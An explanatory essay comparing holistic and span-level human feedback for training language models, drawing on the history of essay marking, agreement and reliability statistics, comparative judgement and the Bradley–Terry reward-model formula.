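# Holistic versus span-level human feedback for training language models

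## What raters are asked to do, and how agreement is measured

Raters, also called annotators or labellers, judge a language model's replies so that developers can use the judgments to train it. In holistic feedback, the rater gives one verdict on the whole reply, while in span-level feedback, the rater marks particular stretches of it as good or bad, often with a reason.

Examiners of student essays have argued over a similar choice since the 1930s. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe a British trial from around 1934 in which ten teachers marked seventy-five essays by general impression (holistic scoring) and another seventy-five criterion by criterion (analytic scoring). The research that followed studied people who mark texts, not language models, so any lesson for training models is an inference.

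### One answer, judged five ways

Suppose that a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, and a model replies:

The Sun is about 150 million kilometres from Earth. Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so sunlight takes about 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, to reach Earth.

The second sentence is false, since light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second. The clause about the Sun's age is true but irrelevant to the question. The conclusion is right but does not follow from the figures above it, which would give 5,000 seconds.

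A rater might give the reply an overall mark of 3 out of 5. If the developer supplies a second answer, "About eight minutes", and asks only which is better, the same rater might pick the second. That choice is a whole-response preference. Neither the mark nor the preference records the rater's reason, and another rater could give the same 3 out of 5 because they disliked the style and missed the error.

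Analytic scoring would produce several marks, such as 2 for accuracy, 4 for relevance and 5 for clarity. A developer could see from these that the main problem is accuracy, but not which fact is wrong. With span-level feedback, the rater highlights the second sentence and labels it false, then highlights the clause about the Sun's age and labels it irrelevant.

In step-level feedback, the last method, raters label each step of the reasoning. The distance is correct and the speed is incorrect. The division is harder to label because one rater will accept 500 seconds as true, and another will reject it because it does not follow from the line before. Raters need a rule for such cases before they start.

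The terms "holistic" and "span-level" conflate three separate choices: the unit the rater judges (the whole text or part of it), the number of criteria, and the form of the answer (an absolute mark or a comparison).

| Judgment | Unit | Criteria | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | Whole | One | Absolute |
| Whole-response preference | Whole | One | Comparison |
| Analytic marks | Whole | Several | Absolute |
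| Highlighted spans | Part | Usually several | Absolute |
| Step labels | Part | Usually one, correctness | Absolute |

A rater could also say which of two answers is more accurate and which is clearer, or which of two versions of a sentence is better.

Two surveys of human feedback make similar distinctions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify feedback along nine dimensions. One is granularity, which for generated text ranges from single words through sentences and reasoning steps to whole tasks. Another separates absolute from relative judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also includes granularity, and uses "arity" for whether the rater judges an item alone or against others. Neither survey classifies feedback by the number of criteria. The closest distinction in both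 is between feedback on a concrete piece of behaviour and feedback on an abstract feature of it.

A study that compares whole-response preferences with highlighted spans changes three things at once: whether raters locate the fault, whether they name its kind, and whether they judge each response on its own or against another. If the spans produce a better model, any of these changes could explain the gain.

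Analytic scoring divides quality into criteria, but each criterion still covers the whole text. In *Effects of structured small-group student talk as collaborative prewriting discussions*, for instance, raters marked the essays of Chinese students of English on a widely used 100-point scale: up to 30 for content, 20 each for organisation and vocabulary, 25 for language use and 5 for mechanics. A student who gets 15 for language use learns that the grammar is weak, but not which sentences are at fault. Essay research on analytic scoring is therefore relevant to whether raters can keep several criteria apart, but much less relevant to whether they can find and mark an error.

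Span-level feedback is more like the old practice of counting errors than like analytic scoring. Carr, in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, notes that some writers in the 1970s and early 1980s called any method that did not count features "holistic", a usage that has since disappeared. By that definition, analytic scoring with broad criteria would also have been holistic.

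### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a model on human ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect preferences between pairs of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then have the first model generate new responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards responses that score well. The usual reward model uses a formula from Bradley and Terry, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), where R is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that these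 probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check, and AI systems supply many of the judgments that once came only from people.

A preference label tells the reward model only which of two whole texts the rater preferred. When a rater rejects the sunlight answer, the label counts against the correct distance and the correct conclusion as well as the false speed. The reward model can learn which of them caused the rejection only from many other comparisons, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, coarse feedback gives the rater more context but leaves this problem to the learning algorithm, while fine feedback is much easier to learn from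 but often tedious or impractical for people to give.

### Percent agreement and kappa

For any rating task, a developer or examiner wants to know how closely a second rater would agree with the first. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters who answer at random also agree some of the time, and very often when one answer is much more common than the other.

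Kappa corrects for agreement that occurs by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Suppose two raters accept or reject a hundred answers and agree on ninety. If each accepts half, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each accepts ninety, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44, even though the raters still agree on ninety answers.

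When ratings form an ordered scale, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two annotators sorted model answers into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned, and each rechecked 135 of the other's. They agreed on 81.9% of the 270 rechecked answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.801. The weights were quadratic, so a disagreement between aligned and misaligned counted four times as much as one between neighbouring categories. The annotators had also written the questions, which probably helped them agree.

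Kappa can mislead when one answer is rare. In *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for checking AI answers against retrieved documents, two annotators judged whether documents supported each of thirty statements. They agreed on 29, but one annotator had said yes to all thirty, so the agreement expected by chance was just as high, and kappa was exactly 0. This is a risk for span-level feedback because "no error" is by far the most common label for the spans of a decent answer.

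*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely agreement measures can differ on the same annotations. Its 46 paid annotators graded documents retrieved by search systems rather than model responses, but agreement is calculated the same way. The researchers used the grades to work out which of two systems each annotator favoured. Pairs of annotators favoured the same system in 72.1% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.421, so a study reporting 72% agreement and another reporting a kappa of 0.42 may be describing the same behaviour. When asked whether a document answered the query completely, annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for this yes-or-no question was 0.411, although the figures imply that pairs gave the same answer about 88% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers.

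Agreement on spans also depends on the rule for counting a match. Two raters may both object to the speed of light given in the example, but one may highlight the whole sentence and the other only the number. Readers need to know the rule before comparing agreement on spans with agreement on whole responses.

### Reliability and the pooling of marks

Essay researchers more often report a reliability coefficient. This is the share of the variation in marks that is consistent, so that it would reappear if an equally qualified marker marked the same essays again. With two markers, the usual estimate is the correlation between their marks. *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability* (Brown, 2007) studied 6,875 students who sat a writing test at the University of Hawai‘i. On one topic, the first and second ratings correlated at 0.51, so about half of the variation in a single rating was consistent.

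Two raters' marks can correlate perfectly even if the raters never agree, as when one always gives two points less than the other. The literature sometimes confuses correlation with agreement. Carr repeats an argument by the writing researcher Liz Hamp-Lyons that a correlation coefficient of 0.70 means that raters are in only 49% agreement. The 49% is 0.70 squared, which is the share of the variation in one rater's marks that a straight-line prediction from the other's would account for, not the proportion of essays on which the two agree.

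One remedy for unreliable marks is pooled scoring, in which several raters mark a text independently and the examiner adds or averages the results. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. If one marker has reliability r, then k pooled markers have

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

When an examiner adds k marks, the part on which markers agree is the same in each mark, so its variance grows with k². The accidental parts are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only with k. The ratio of shared variance to total variance, k²·r / (k²·r + k·(1 − r)), simplifies to the formula.

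One study of essay marking found that the pooled scores of three markers had a reliability of 0.77. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single marker would have a reliability of 0.77 / (3 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.53, and six markers would reach about 0.87. Going from one marker to three therefore adds 0.24, while going from three to six adds only 0.10.

Pooling ratings from several annotators can change whether the data count as reliable. For one annotator's grade, Schmidt and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.571 (Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also works for scales and any number of raters). This is below the usual threshold for reliable data. For the average grade of a panel, they report 0.802, which counts as good. Starting from 0.571, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.80 for the average of three annotators. Any comparison of holistic with analytic or span-level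 judgments therefore has to hold the number of raters fixed, or the effect of pooling will look like an effect of the method.

The formula assumes that markers are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If every marker overrates long answers, averaging their scores does not reduce that error.

### Writers, tasks and raters

Raters are only one source of inconsistency, since people also write better on some days and some topics than on others. Haswell and Elliot summarise a 1946 article in which Paul Diederich, an American examiner, reported that a quarter of students at the University of Chicago got a different score on a second essay written three weeks after the first.

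Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, is a method for measuring several such sources together. The researcher collects marks for many writers, on more than one task and with more than one rating of each text, then divides the total variation among its causes. Some of it reflects lasting differences between writers, some arises because some writers do well on one task and badly on the next, and some comes from different ratings of the same text. The researcher can then calculate the effect of adding tasks or raters without running the examination again.

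The students in Brown's study each wrote two essays, one in response to a reading and one from personal experience, and each essay received two ratings. By Brown's estimates, about 30% of the variation in a single rating came from general differences between students, 22% from students doing better on one topic than on the other, and 48% from differences between ratings of the same essay. Brown's table of projections shows what this means for an examiner who can afford four ratings per student:

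| Use of four ratings | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|
| Four ratings of one essay | 0.462 |
| Two ratings of each of two essays | 0.561 |
| One rating of each of four essays | 0.627 |

Even a hundred ratings of one essay would reach only 0.564, because no number of raters can reveal how the student would have written on another topic. (Brown's text gives 0.632 for the examination as actually run, but in the table that value belongs to four ratings on each of the two topics.)

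For the same students, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for four ratings of one essay, while the table gives 0.462. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different things. The higher one estimates how well another team of markers would reproduce the marks for that essay, and the lower one estimates how well the marks reflect the student's writing in general. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* reports a similar gap. Two readers' marks for the same piece of coursework correlated at 0.70, but the average across two pieces had a reliability of 0.54. Its authors call the 0.54 estimate conservative because the two tasks were not strictly parallel.

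By inference, the same distinction applies to language models, where the model is the writer and the user's request is the task. A developer comparing two models should probably spread ratings over many requests. When the ratings are labels for a reward model, the verdict on each response needs to be right, so agreement among raters on a single text is more relevant.

### Reliability and validity

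Reliability is the consistency of marks, and validity is how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. A rater who scores answers only by length will be almost perfectly reliable, but will always prefer the flawed sunlight answer to "About eight minutes". According to Brown, scores can be reliable without being valid, but they cannot be more valid than they are reliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next month and pass any test of consistency, even if the developer meant something else. Agreement between raters can likewise be high because they share a misreading, or because of a bias in how they mark, such as the halo effect,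 in which an overall impression influences marks meant for separate criteria.

Disagreement between raters is not always error. Edward White, a leading American advocate of holistic scoring quoted by Brown, held that a complex piece of writing may have no single correct mark, and that differing judgments bring readers closer to its value than unanimity would. His view favours pooling scores, since an average reflects each reader's judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues are more cautious about averages. If raters disagree because they value different things, a developer may want to represent those differences. If they disagree because they understood the question differently, the average describes no one's opinion, and the developer should rewrite the question. Some raters may have no settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data, the majority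 verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

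## The case for judging the whole response

Supporters of holistic judgment make two main arguments. First, the quality of a text depends on how its parts fit together, so a rater who marks the parts separately will miss something. Second, overall judgments are quick, so an examiner can collect several for each text and pool them. Most of the evidence from essay marking concerns pooling, which could work well even if the first argument were wrong.

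### General impression marking in Britain

The argument for judging work as a whole is older than the research on it. Pilkington (1967), in *The Problem of Subjectivity in Marking in English Composition*, traces one version to the American researcher Earl Hudelson, who wrote in 1923 that nobody can judge a painting by appreciating its pigments, design, frame and canvas separately. The British psychologist Cyril Burt held that an examiner should judge a candidate's work by its general form, or Gestalt, because some of its qualities "could scarcely be catalogued". But he also thought analytic marking was one of the best ways to train a new examiner.

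Burt also took part in the first large test of the two methods, which he, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes published in 1936 as *The Marks of Examiners*. This was the trial in which ten teachers marked two sets of seventy-five essays. The essays came from an examination that 400,000 to 500,000 children aged ten to twelve took each year for places in secondary schools. The teachers marked the first set out of 100 by impression, with no marking scheme. For the second set, which was of similar quality, they gave separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting.

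According to Pilkington, the analytic scheme raised the average mark and brought the teachers' standards closer together. But the researchers also measured how erratically each teacher marked, after allowing for that teacher's general severity, and found no appreciable difference between the methods. The average spread of marks was also the same, so neither method separated strong candidates from weak ones more sharply.

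The analytic scheme had therefore reduced the kind of error that is easier to correct. If one teacher always gives five marks fewer than the others, an examiner can add five. The examiner can't make the same correction for a teacher who is five marks too harsh on one essay and five too generous on the next. Burt's analysis suggested pooling marks instead. Haswell and Elliot credit the study with showing that several teachers' combined impression marks were more reliable than any one teacher's mark.

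Later trials comparing impression marking with analytic marking had mixed results. B. M. D. Cast, a psychology student, had twelve teachers mark forty schoolgirls' essays and reported in 1939 and 1940 that analytic marking was slightly better at telling candidates apart. However, the teachers found the best analytic scheme "laborious and unpopular". Hartog repeated the comparison in 1941 and found no particular advantage for analytic marking.

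By then an English county was using pooled impressions in a real examination. In the spring of 1940 R. K. Robertson, the chief examiner for Devon, set an essay for about 2,500 children who had scored in the middle third of a short-answer test. Four teachers independently read each essay quickly and marked it on a 13-point scale. Robertson then averaged their marks. Stephen Wiseman, who later took over as chief examiner, described the system in 1949, after nine years of use.

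Pilkington reproduces some of Wiseman's instructions. Teachers were to judge the whole performance without subtotals, at about fifty essays an hour, and not to look for particular things and penalise their absence. A teacher who began to think "I'm giving rather high marks" had to stop and dismiss the thought, because other children's marks were irrelevant.

When marking school essays analytically, Wiseman often found that the obviously best essay did not come top, and concluded that "the total gestalt is more than the sum of the parts". This argument concerns validity rather than reliability, and it depends on trusting Wiseman's judgment of which essay was best. Someone who trusted the analytic marks could say that judgment was wrong. Some evidence also suggests that the parts account for most of the whole. E. Percival reported in 1966 that a combination of four traits (fluency, effective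 language, accuracy of composition and spelling) correlated with impression marks at 0.93 for boys and 0.81 for girls. Percival nonetheless believed that good writing integrates such elements rather than merely sticking them together.

Wiseman, the leading British advocate of impression marking, conceded that analytic methods have "obvious advantages" for teaching. Hudelson had similarly argued in 1923 that a teacher needs to diagnose merits and defects, whereas society is usually concerned with the general effect. Both writers wanted overall marks for ranking candidates. A developer who compares two finished models is also ranking, but one who uses feedback to change a model is doing something closer to teaching. If the analogy holds, Wiseman would have recommended marking the parts of a response for training. The analogy is limited, though, because a pupil can read and understand a comment,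 while a training algorithm adjusts a model to fit numerical scores.

### What pooling can and cannot do

Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, explains that Wiseman chose the four teachers for their self-consistency. When a teacher marked the same essays again, the two sets of marks had to correlate at 0.7 or more. Wiseman welcomed disagreement between teachers, because then each composition "is illuminated by beams from different angles". He defined the true mark as the pooled judgment of an infinite number of markers.

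In 1967 the researcher Roy Cox objected that pooling was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose that the variation in one rater's marks has three sources: merit that all raters recognise (a share m), the rater's own settled tastes (t) and chance (e), where m + t + e = 1. If a team of k raters marks the same essays twice, the correlation between its two sets of totals will be

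(k·m + t) / (k·m + t + e).

If a different team does the second marking, the correlation will be

k·m / (k·m + t + e).

Four raters with m = 0.5, t = 0.2 and e = 0.3 would reproduce their own totals with a correlation of 0.88, and a new team's totals would correlate with theirs at 0.80. Four raters who are individually consistent but share no view of merit (m = 0, t = 0.95, e = 0.05) would reproduce their own totals with a correlation of 0.95, but a new team's totals would be uncorrelated with theirs.

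Cox feared the second case, in which raters are highly self-consistent but agree poorly with each other. A. E. G. Pilliner answered in 1969 that the objection holds only in that case. When raters agree fairly well, the total reflects the team's consensus and becomes more reliable as the team grows.

The same distinction affects Wiseman's best-known figure, a reliability of up to 0.946. Brooks notes that later researchers questioned whether it measured agreement between raters or only raters' consistency with themselves. Douglas Finlayson's 1951 study of 197 Edinburgh children suggests how much this matters. Haswell and Elliot report that he estimated the pooled marks of four raters would correlate at 0.94 with the same raters' second marking. When he allowed for raters' personal tastes and for children's good and bad days, his estimate for a team of three was 0.79, rising to 0.88 if each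 child wrote two essays.

The British study with the strongest result is *Multiple Marking of English Compositions*, which James Britton, Nancy Martin and Harold Rosen published in 1966. They used 500 essays from the exam that British pupils took at about sixteen. Three raters marked each essay by impression on a 20-point scale, with brief written instructions and no training or discussion, while a fourth marked mechanical accuracy. The pooled impression marks had a reliability of 0.77, higher than that of two Cambridge examination board markers using the board's usual analytic method. The impression marks also agreed better with independent judgments of the essays' qualities.

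This comparison changed the number of raters along with the method. The official method was "marking by individual examiners", as Brooks quotes from the study, so three raters were compared with one. A single impression mark in Britton's study would have had a reliability of only about 0.53. H. Lamb's 1953 experiment comes closer to separating the two effects because it included impression marks from both individuals and teams. Pilkington reports that, by every criterion, team impressions came first, analytic marks second and individual impressions last. So the team's advantage came from pooling, and an examiner with only one rater might do better with an analytic scheme.

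Wiseman and Britton reply that a rater can form an impression so quickly that several impressions take no longer than one analytic marking. If so, comparing three impressions with one analytic mark is fair for an examiner with a fixed amount of marking time, though it cannot show which kind of judgment is better in itself.

Other studies support pooling but don't compare it with analytic marking. In a 1976 study, Wood and Quinn had ten examiners mark 100 essays by impression, then calculated the results for all forty-five possible pairs. Every pair was more consistent than the most consistent single examiner. Pairing lenient examiners with severe ones helped little more than pairing at random. In a 1971 study of biology essays, A. M. Lucas found that adding a second opinion brought the largest gain.

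An earlier study of 290 biology scripts provides less clear evidence. The marks of its four teachers correlated at 0.64 on average. The combined marks of pairs of teachers correlated at 0.84, higher than the 0.78 expected from the Spearman–Brown formula for two pairs with no teacher in common. The researchers paired each teacher with every other, so some of the pairs they compared may have shared a teacher, which would raise the correlation.

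*Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, found strong evidence for double marking in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s but only slight gains in later ones. One unpublished study used 512,224 marks from live examinations in six subjects and found small improvements across a range of question types. Another study, from 2005, found that pairing examiners brought marks significantly closer to the senior examiner's for at most a quarter of them.

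Ofqual suggests that changes in the examinations may explain the difference. The 2005 study also treated the senior examiner's mark as the standard, whereas Wiseman's true mark was the average of everyone's marks. The large study analysed marks for single questions rather than whole scripts, and raters have less to disagree about when a question is short and has a detailed marking scheme. This suggests that pooling should help most with open-ended model responses, such as stories or advice, and least with questions that have one checkable answer.

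### Holistic scoring in America

American examiners adopted holistic scoring in response to unreliable essay scores. Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that the College Board, which runs admissions tests for American universities, stopped using essays in 1941, and that testing specialists had long distrusted essays because readers disagreed on scores. English teachers protested against writing tests that did not require students to write.

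Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman answered the protest in 1966 with *The Measurement of Writing Ability*. They needed a trustworthy measure of writing to check the College Board's English test, including its multiple-choice questions. They collected five essays from each student and had five readers score each essay holistically on a three-point scale, which gave twenty-five readings per student. They wrote that efforts to make single readers more reliable seemed to have been "going in the wrong direction" and that the solution was to have several people read each essay. They concluded that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and that essays added information the other questions did not.

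The design averages out the luck of both reader and topic, but it is impractical for an ordinary examination. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) examines a full-scale scoring in which 145 readers scored about 80,000 twenty-minute essays in a week. In a sample of 125 papers, a single reading had an average reliability of 0.41, and the sum of two readings, which was the score students received, had a reliability of 0.577. By the Spearman–Brown formula, five readings of one such essay would have reached about 0.78.

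On the last day, the reliability of a single reading fell to 0.26. Coffman and colleagues thought the readers had probably become less careful as they neared the end. The case for pooling quick judgments depends on raters staying attentive through a great many of them, and developers who buy preference labels in bulk presumably face the same risk of flagging attention.

American practice then moved away from Wiseman's tolerance of disagreement. Haswell and Elliot distinguish two methods of scoring. In pooled-rater scoring, examiners add up independent marks however far apart they are. In adjusted-rater scoring, readers train on sample essays, and a further reading or a discussion settles large differences. Paul Diederich used adjusted-rater scoring at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and estimated that readers with common standards would need to reconsider only one paper in ten or twelve.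 This method was for decades the most popular form of holistic scoring in the United States.

Adjusted scoring raises agreement but makes it weaker evidence of merit, since readers may just have learned the same rules. Huot argues that holistic scoring came from the same thinking as the multiple-choice tests it partly replaced, because it was meant to produce reliable scores, and that no English or composition scholars played a major role in developing it. Examiners can also give similar scores for different reasons. Ofqual cites a 2001 study by Shi in which examiners' holistic scores did not differ significantly but their reasons differed greatly.

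### Comparative judgement

Wiseman told teachers to judge each child's essay without comparing it to the others. In comparative judgement, by contrast, a rater reads two texts and says which is better, and a statistical model uses many such choices to place all the texts on one scale.

The method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. Thurstone assumed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, following the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that a rater chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. Raters nearly always make the same choice when two essays are far apart in quality and split when they are close, so an examiner can work out the difference in quality from how often raters choose each essay. If raters choose essay A over essay B 84% of the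 time, A is one unit better, where the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If they choose A 98% of the time, it is about two units better.

Comparing essays removes one of the problems Hartog found. A severe rater who would take ten marks off every essay takes ten off both essays in a pair, so the choice stays the same. Other biases, such as a preference for long essays, remain.

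Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that is simpler to calculate. It gives each text a positive strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters should choose A over B three times in four. If B is also three times as strong as a third text, C, then A is nine times as strong as C, and raters should choose A over C nine times in ten. The model makes this prediction even if nobody has compared A with C, so a few comparisons per text can be enough to order a large set.

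The prediction can fail if, for example, raters prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is friendlier. No set of strengths fits those choices, because raters are using different criteria for different pairs. The model will still produce a scale, but it will misdescribe the raters' preferences.

In *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed forty-nine assessments and found that a scale needed 10 to 14 comparisons per text to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Each comparison involves two texts, so an examiner with a hundred essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70.

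Researchers have tried to reduce that number by choosing which texts to compare. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first text wins. This product is 0.25 when the texts are evenly matched and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning. Adaptive comparative judgement therefore uses the results so far to pair texts that seem similar in quality.

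But early results are partly luck. When a mediocre essay wins its first comparisons, the software pairs it with other winners and rarely with essays that lost by bad luck, although those comparisons would expose the mistake. The estimated scores then differ more than the essays' real quality does.

This spread inflates the usual reliability coefficient, which is (V − E) / V, where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average variance due to estimation error. Suppose V should be 2 and E is 0.4, which gives 0.80. If adaptive pairing stretches V to 4 and leaves E unchanged, the coefficient rises to 0.90, although the raters are no more consistent. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, demonstrated the inflation with simulated data in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015). High coefficients from adaptive studies are therefore weak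 evidence that comparison is more reliable than marking. A safer check is to give the same texts to a second group of raters, with pairs chosen independently, and correlate the two sets of scores.

### The same mathematics in a reward model

The usual reward-model formula, 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), is equivalent to a / (a + b), where a and b are the strengths of responses A and B, and each score R is the natural logarithm of a response's strength. A response three times as strong as another therefore scores about 1.1 points higher.

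*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains thirty-six pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on all of them. For each pair, the training penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. If the preferred response scored two points higher than the other, that probability was 0.88 and the penalty was 0.13. If it scored two points lower, the penalty was 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranked wrongly had the most effect on training.

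Essay examiners and AI developers use the formula for different purposes. Examiners only need to estimate a score for each essay in the comparisons. Developers train a reward model to calculate the score from the text, so that it can score responses no rater has seen. Examiners also collect many comparisons of each essay, whereas developers often have only one verdict on a given pair and rely on thousands of similar pairs to average out the errors. Reliability figures for comparative judgement therefore do not transfer directly to reward models, because they describe how well the choices order the texts that raters compared, and a reward model is mainly used to judge new ones.

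The scores are also relative, because adding the same number to the scores of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, their choices cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, or whether the best response in a set is good.

### Whole judgments of model responses

One advantage of judging whole responses is that nobody has to list the possible errors first. Span-level feedback needs error categories and rules for borderline cases, and a list written for factual questions will not suit poems or apologies. A rater can say which of two poems is better without any list, and can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated. However, the developer does not learn what the fault was.

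Some faults also cannot be tied to a single span. A response may contradict itself in two sentences that would each be acceptable alone. A story may have sound sentences but a dull plot. A medical answer may leave out a necessary warning, which a rater cannot highlight because it isn't there. These examples are the modern form of Wiseman's argument. They show that highlighted spans need to be supplemented, but not that an overall verdict is enough, since a rater could highlight spans and add a comment or a separate mark for coherence.

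*Beyond Correctness* (2026) offers evidence on whether people can recognise quality of this kind and whether reward models learn it. Its dataset contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by language models. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then gave each remaining text one overall mark from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the marks differed by at least a point.

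People could therefore often agree on which text was better even when there were few plain errors to mark, which supports judging the whole response. It is unclear how often they agreed, because the researchers discarded the pairs on which people disagreed. Length may also have influenced their choices. The researchers screened out pairs with large differences in length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts still varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

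Reward models did much worse. Four models of the standard kind, which read a response and output a score, picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Two of the four have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error, but the other two were not much better overall. Three models that write out their reasoning before they choose averaged about 65% across the two languages. (The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the English result of the best one.)

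*Beyond Correctness* concludes that current preference training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors. If so, whole-response preferences have been weakest at conveying the qualities that their supporters say only a whole judgment can capture. The data may be at fault rather than the method. If most training pairs differed in accuracy or safety, the models had little chance to learn about style.

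Pooling is the easiest part of the essay tradition to carry over. A developer can ask several people for a quick preference and take the majority or, better, keep the proportion, which distinguishes a three-to-two split from a unanimous vote. Presumably, though, pooling will not remove a taste that all the raters share, such as one for a confident tone, and the reward model will learn that taste more reliably.

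## The case for marking the parts of a response

Pooling several raters' opinions into one number hides what they disagreed about. An examiner who can see that one teacher cares most about ideas and another about spelling can decide how much each should count. Marking the parts of a response also eases the credit assignment problem in training a language model, because the feedback is attached to the sentence at fault.

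### Five schools of readers

Paul Diederich had trained readers in Chicago to apply common standards. In 1959 he and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, studied how readers grade without such training. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) analyses the grades that 53 readers gave to 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, lawyers, business executives, natural and social scientists, and professional writers and editors. The aim was to expose their differences of opinion.

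Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers a single eccentric can add a grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between two readers is a better guide, and it was only 0.31.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the disagreement using factor analysis, a method for finding groups in a table of correlations. Psychologists usually use it to learn which tests rank people in similar ways, but Diederich and his colleagues applied it to readers. Readers whose grades rise and fall together more than the general merit of the papers would explain probably share a standard. The researchers found five such groups, which they called schools of thought. Haswell and Elliot list what the five valued as ideas, form, flavour (roughly, the writer's style and personality),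 mechanics and wording, and say that these labels came from the readers' comments.

Profession seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so neither lawyers nor scientists had a distinct taste.

Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had tried the same method on 20 readers and 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups, but warned that the groups might be due to chance. The 1961 study had nearly eight times as many papers, so its groups are more credible.

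Even so, the five schools explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader, and the rest included substantial agreement about which papers were better. The five factors were correlated, and when the researchers examined those correlations they found one general factor behind them. Haswell and Elliot consider the agreement the real finding and read the study as statistical support for the holistic score, since readers of every school were partly judging the same thing.

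Both readings can be true, because the same grades can reflect a shared judgment of merit and five systematic departures from it. Averaging the grades removes the departures, which is useful to an examiner ranking papers but not to a teacher.

### What a single mark hides

According to Haswell and Elliot, Cyril Burt recognised in the 1930s that a total impression combines distinguishable elements, which readers may value very differently.

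Suppose that one paper deserves 8 out of 10 for ideas and 2 for mechanics, and another deserves 2 for ideas and 8 for mechanics. Reader A gives ideas three times the weight of mechanics, and reader B does the opposite. If each gives a single mark, A gives the first paper 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2, or 6.5, and the second 3.5. B gives them 3.5 and 6.5. The readers appear to disagree about quality, although they agree on how good the ideas and mechanics of both papers are. Averaging the two readers' marks gives each paper a 5, so the examiner cannot tell the papers apart. Separate marks for ideas and mechanics would have shown that the readers disagreed only about the weights.

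Pooling more readers would make the ranking more reliable, but the ranking would still depend on the mix of schools among them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two readers correlate at 0.31, four pooled readers should reach a reliability of about 0.64 and nine should reach 0.80. A panel made up mostly of readers who care about mechanics would produce a consistent ranking that another panel might reject.

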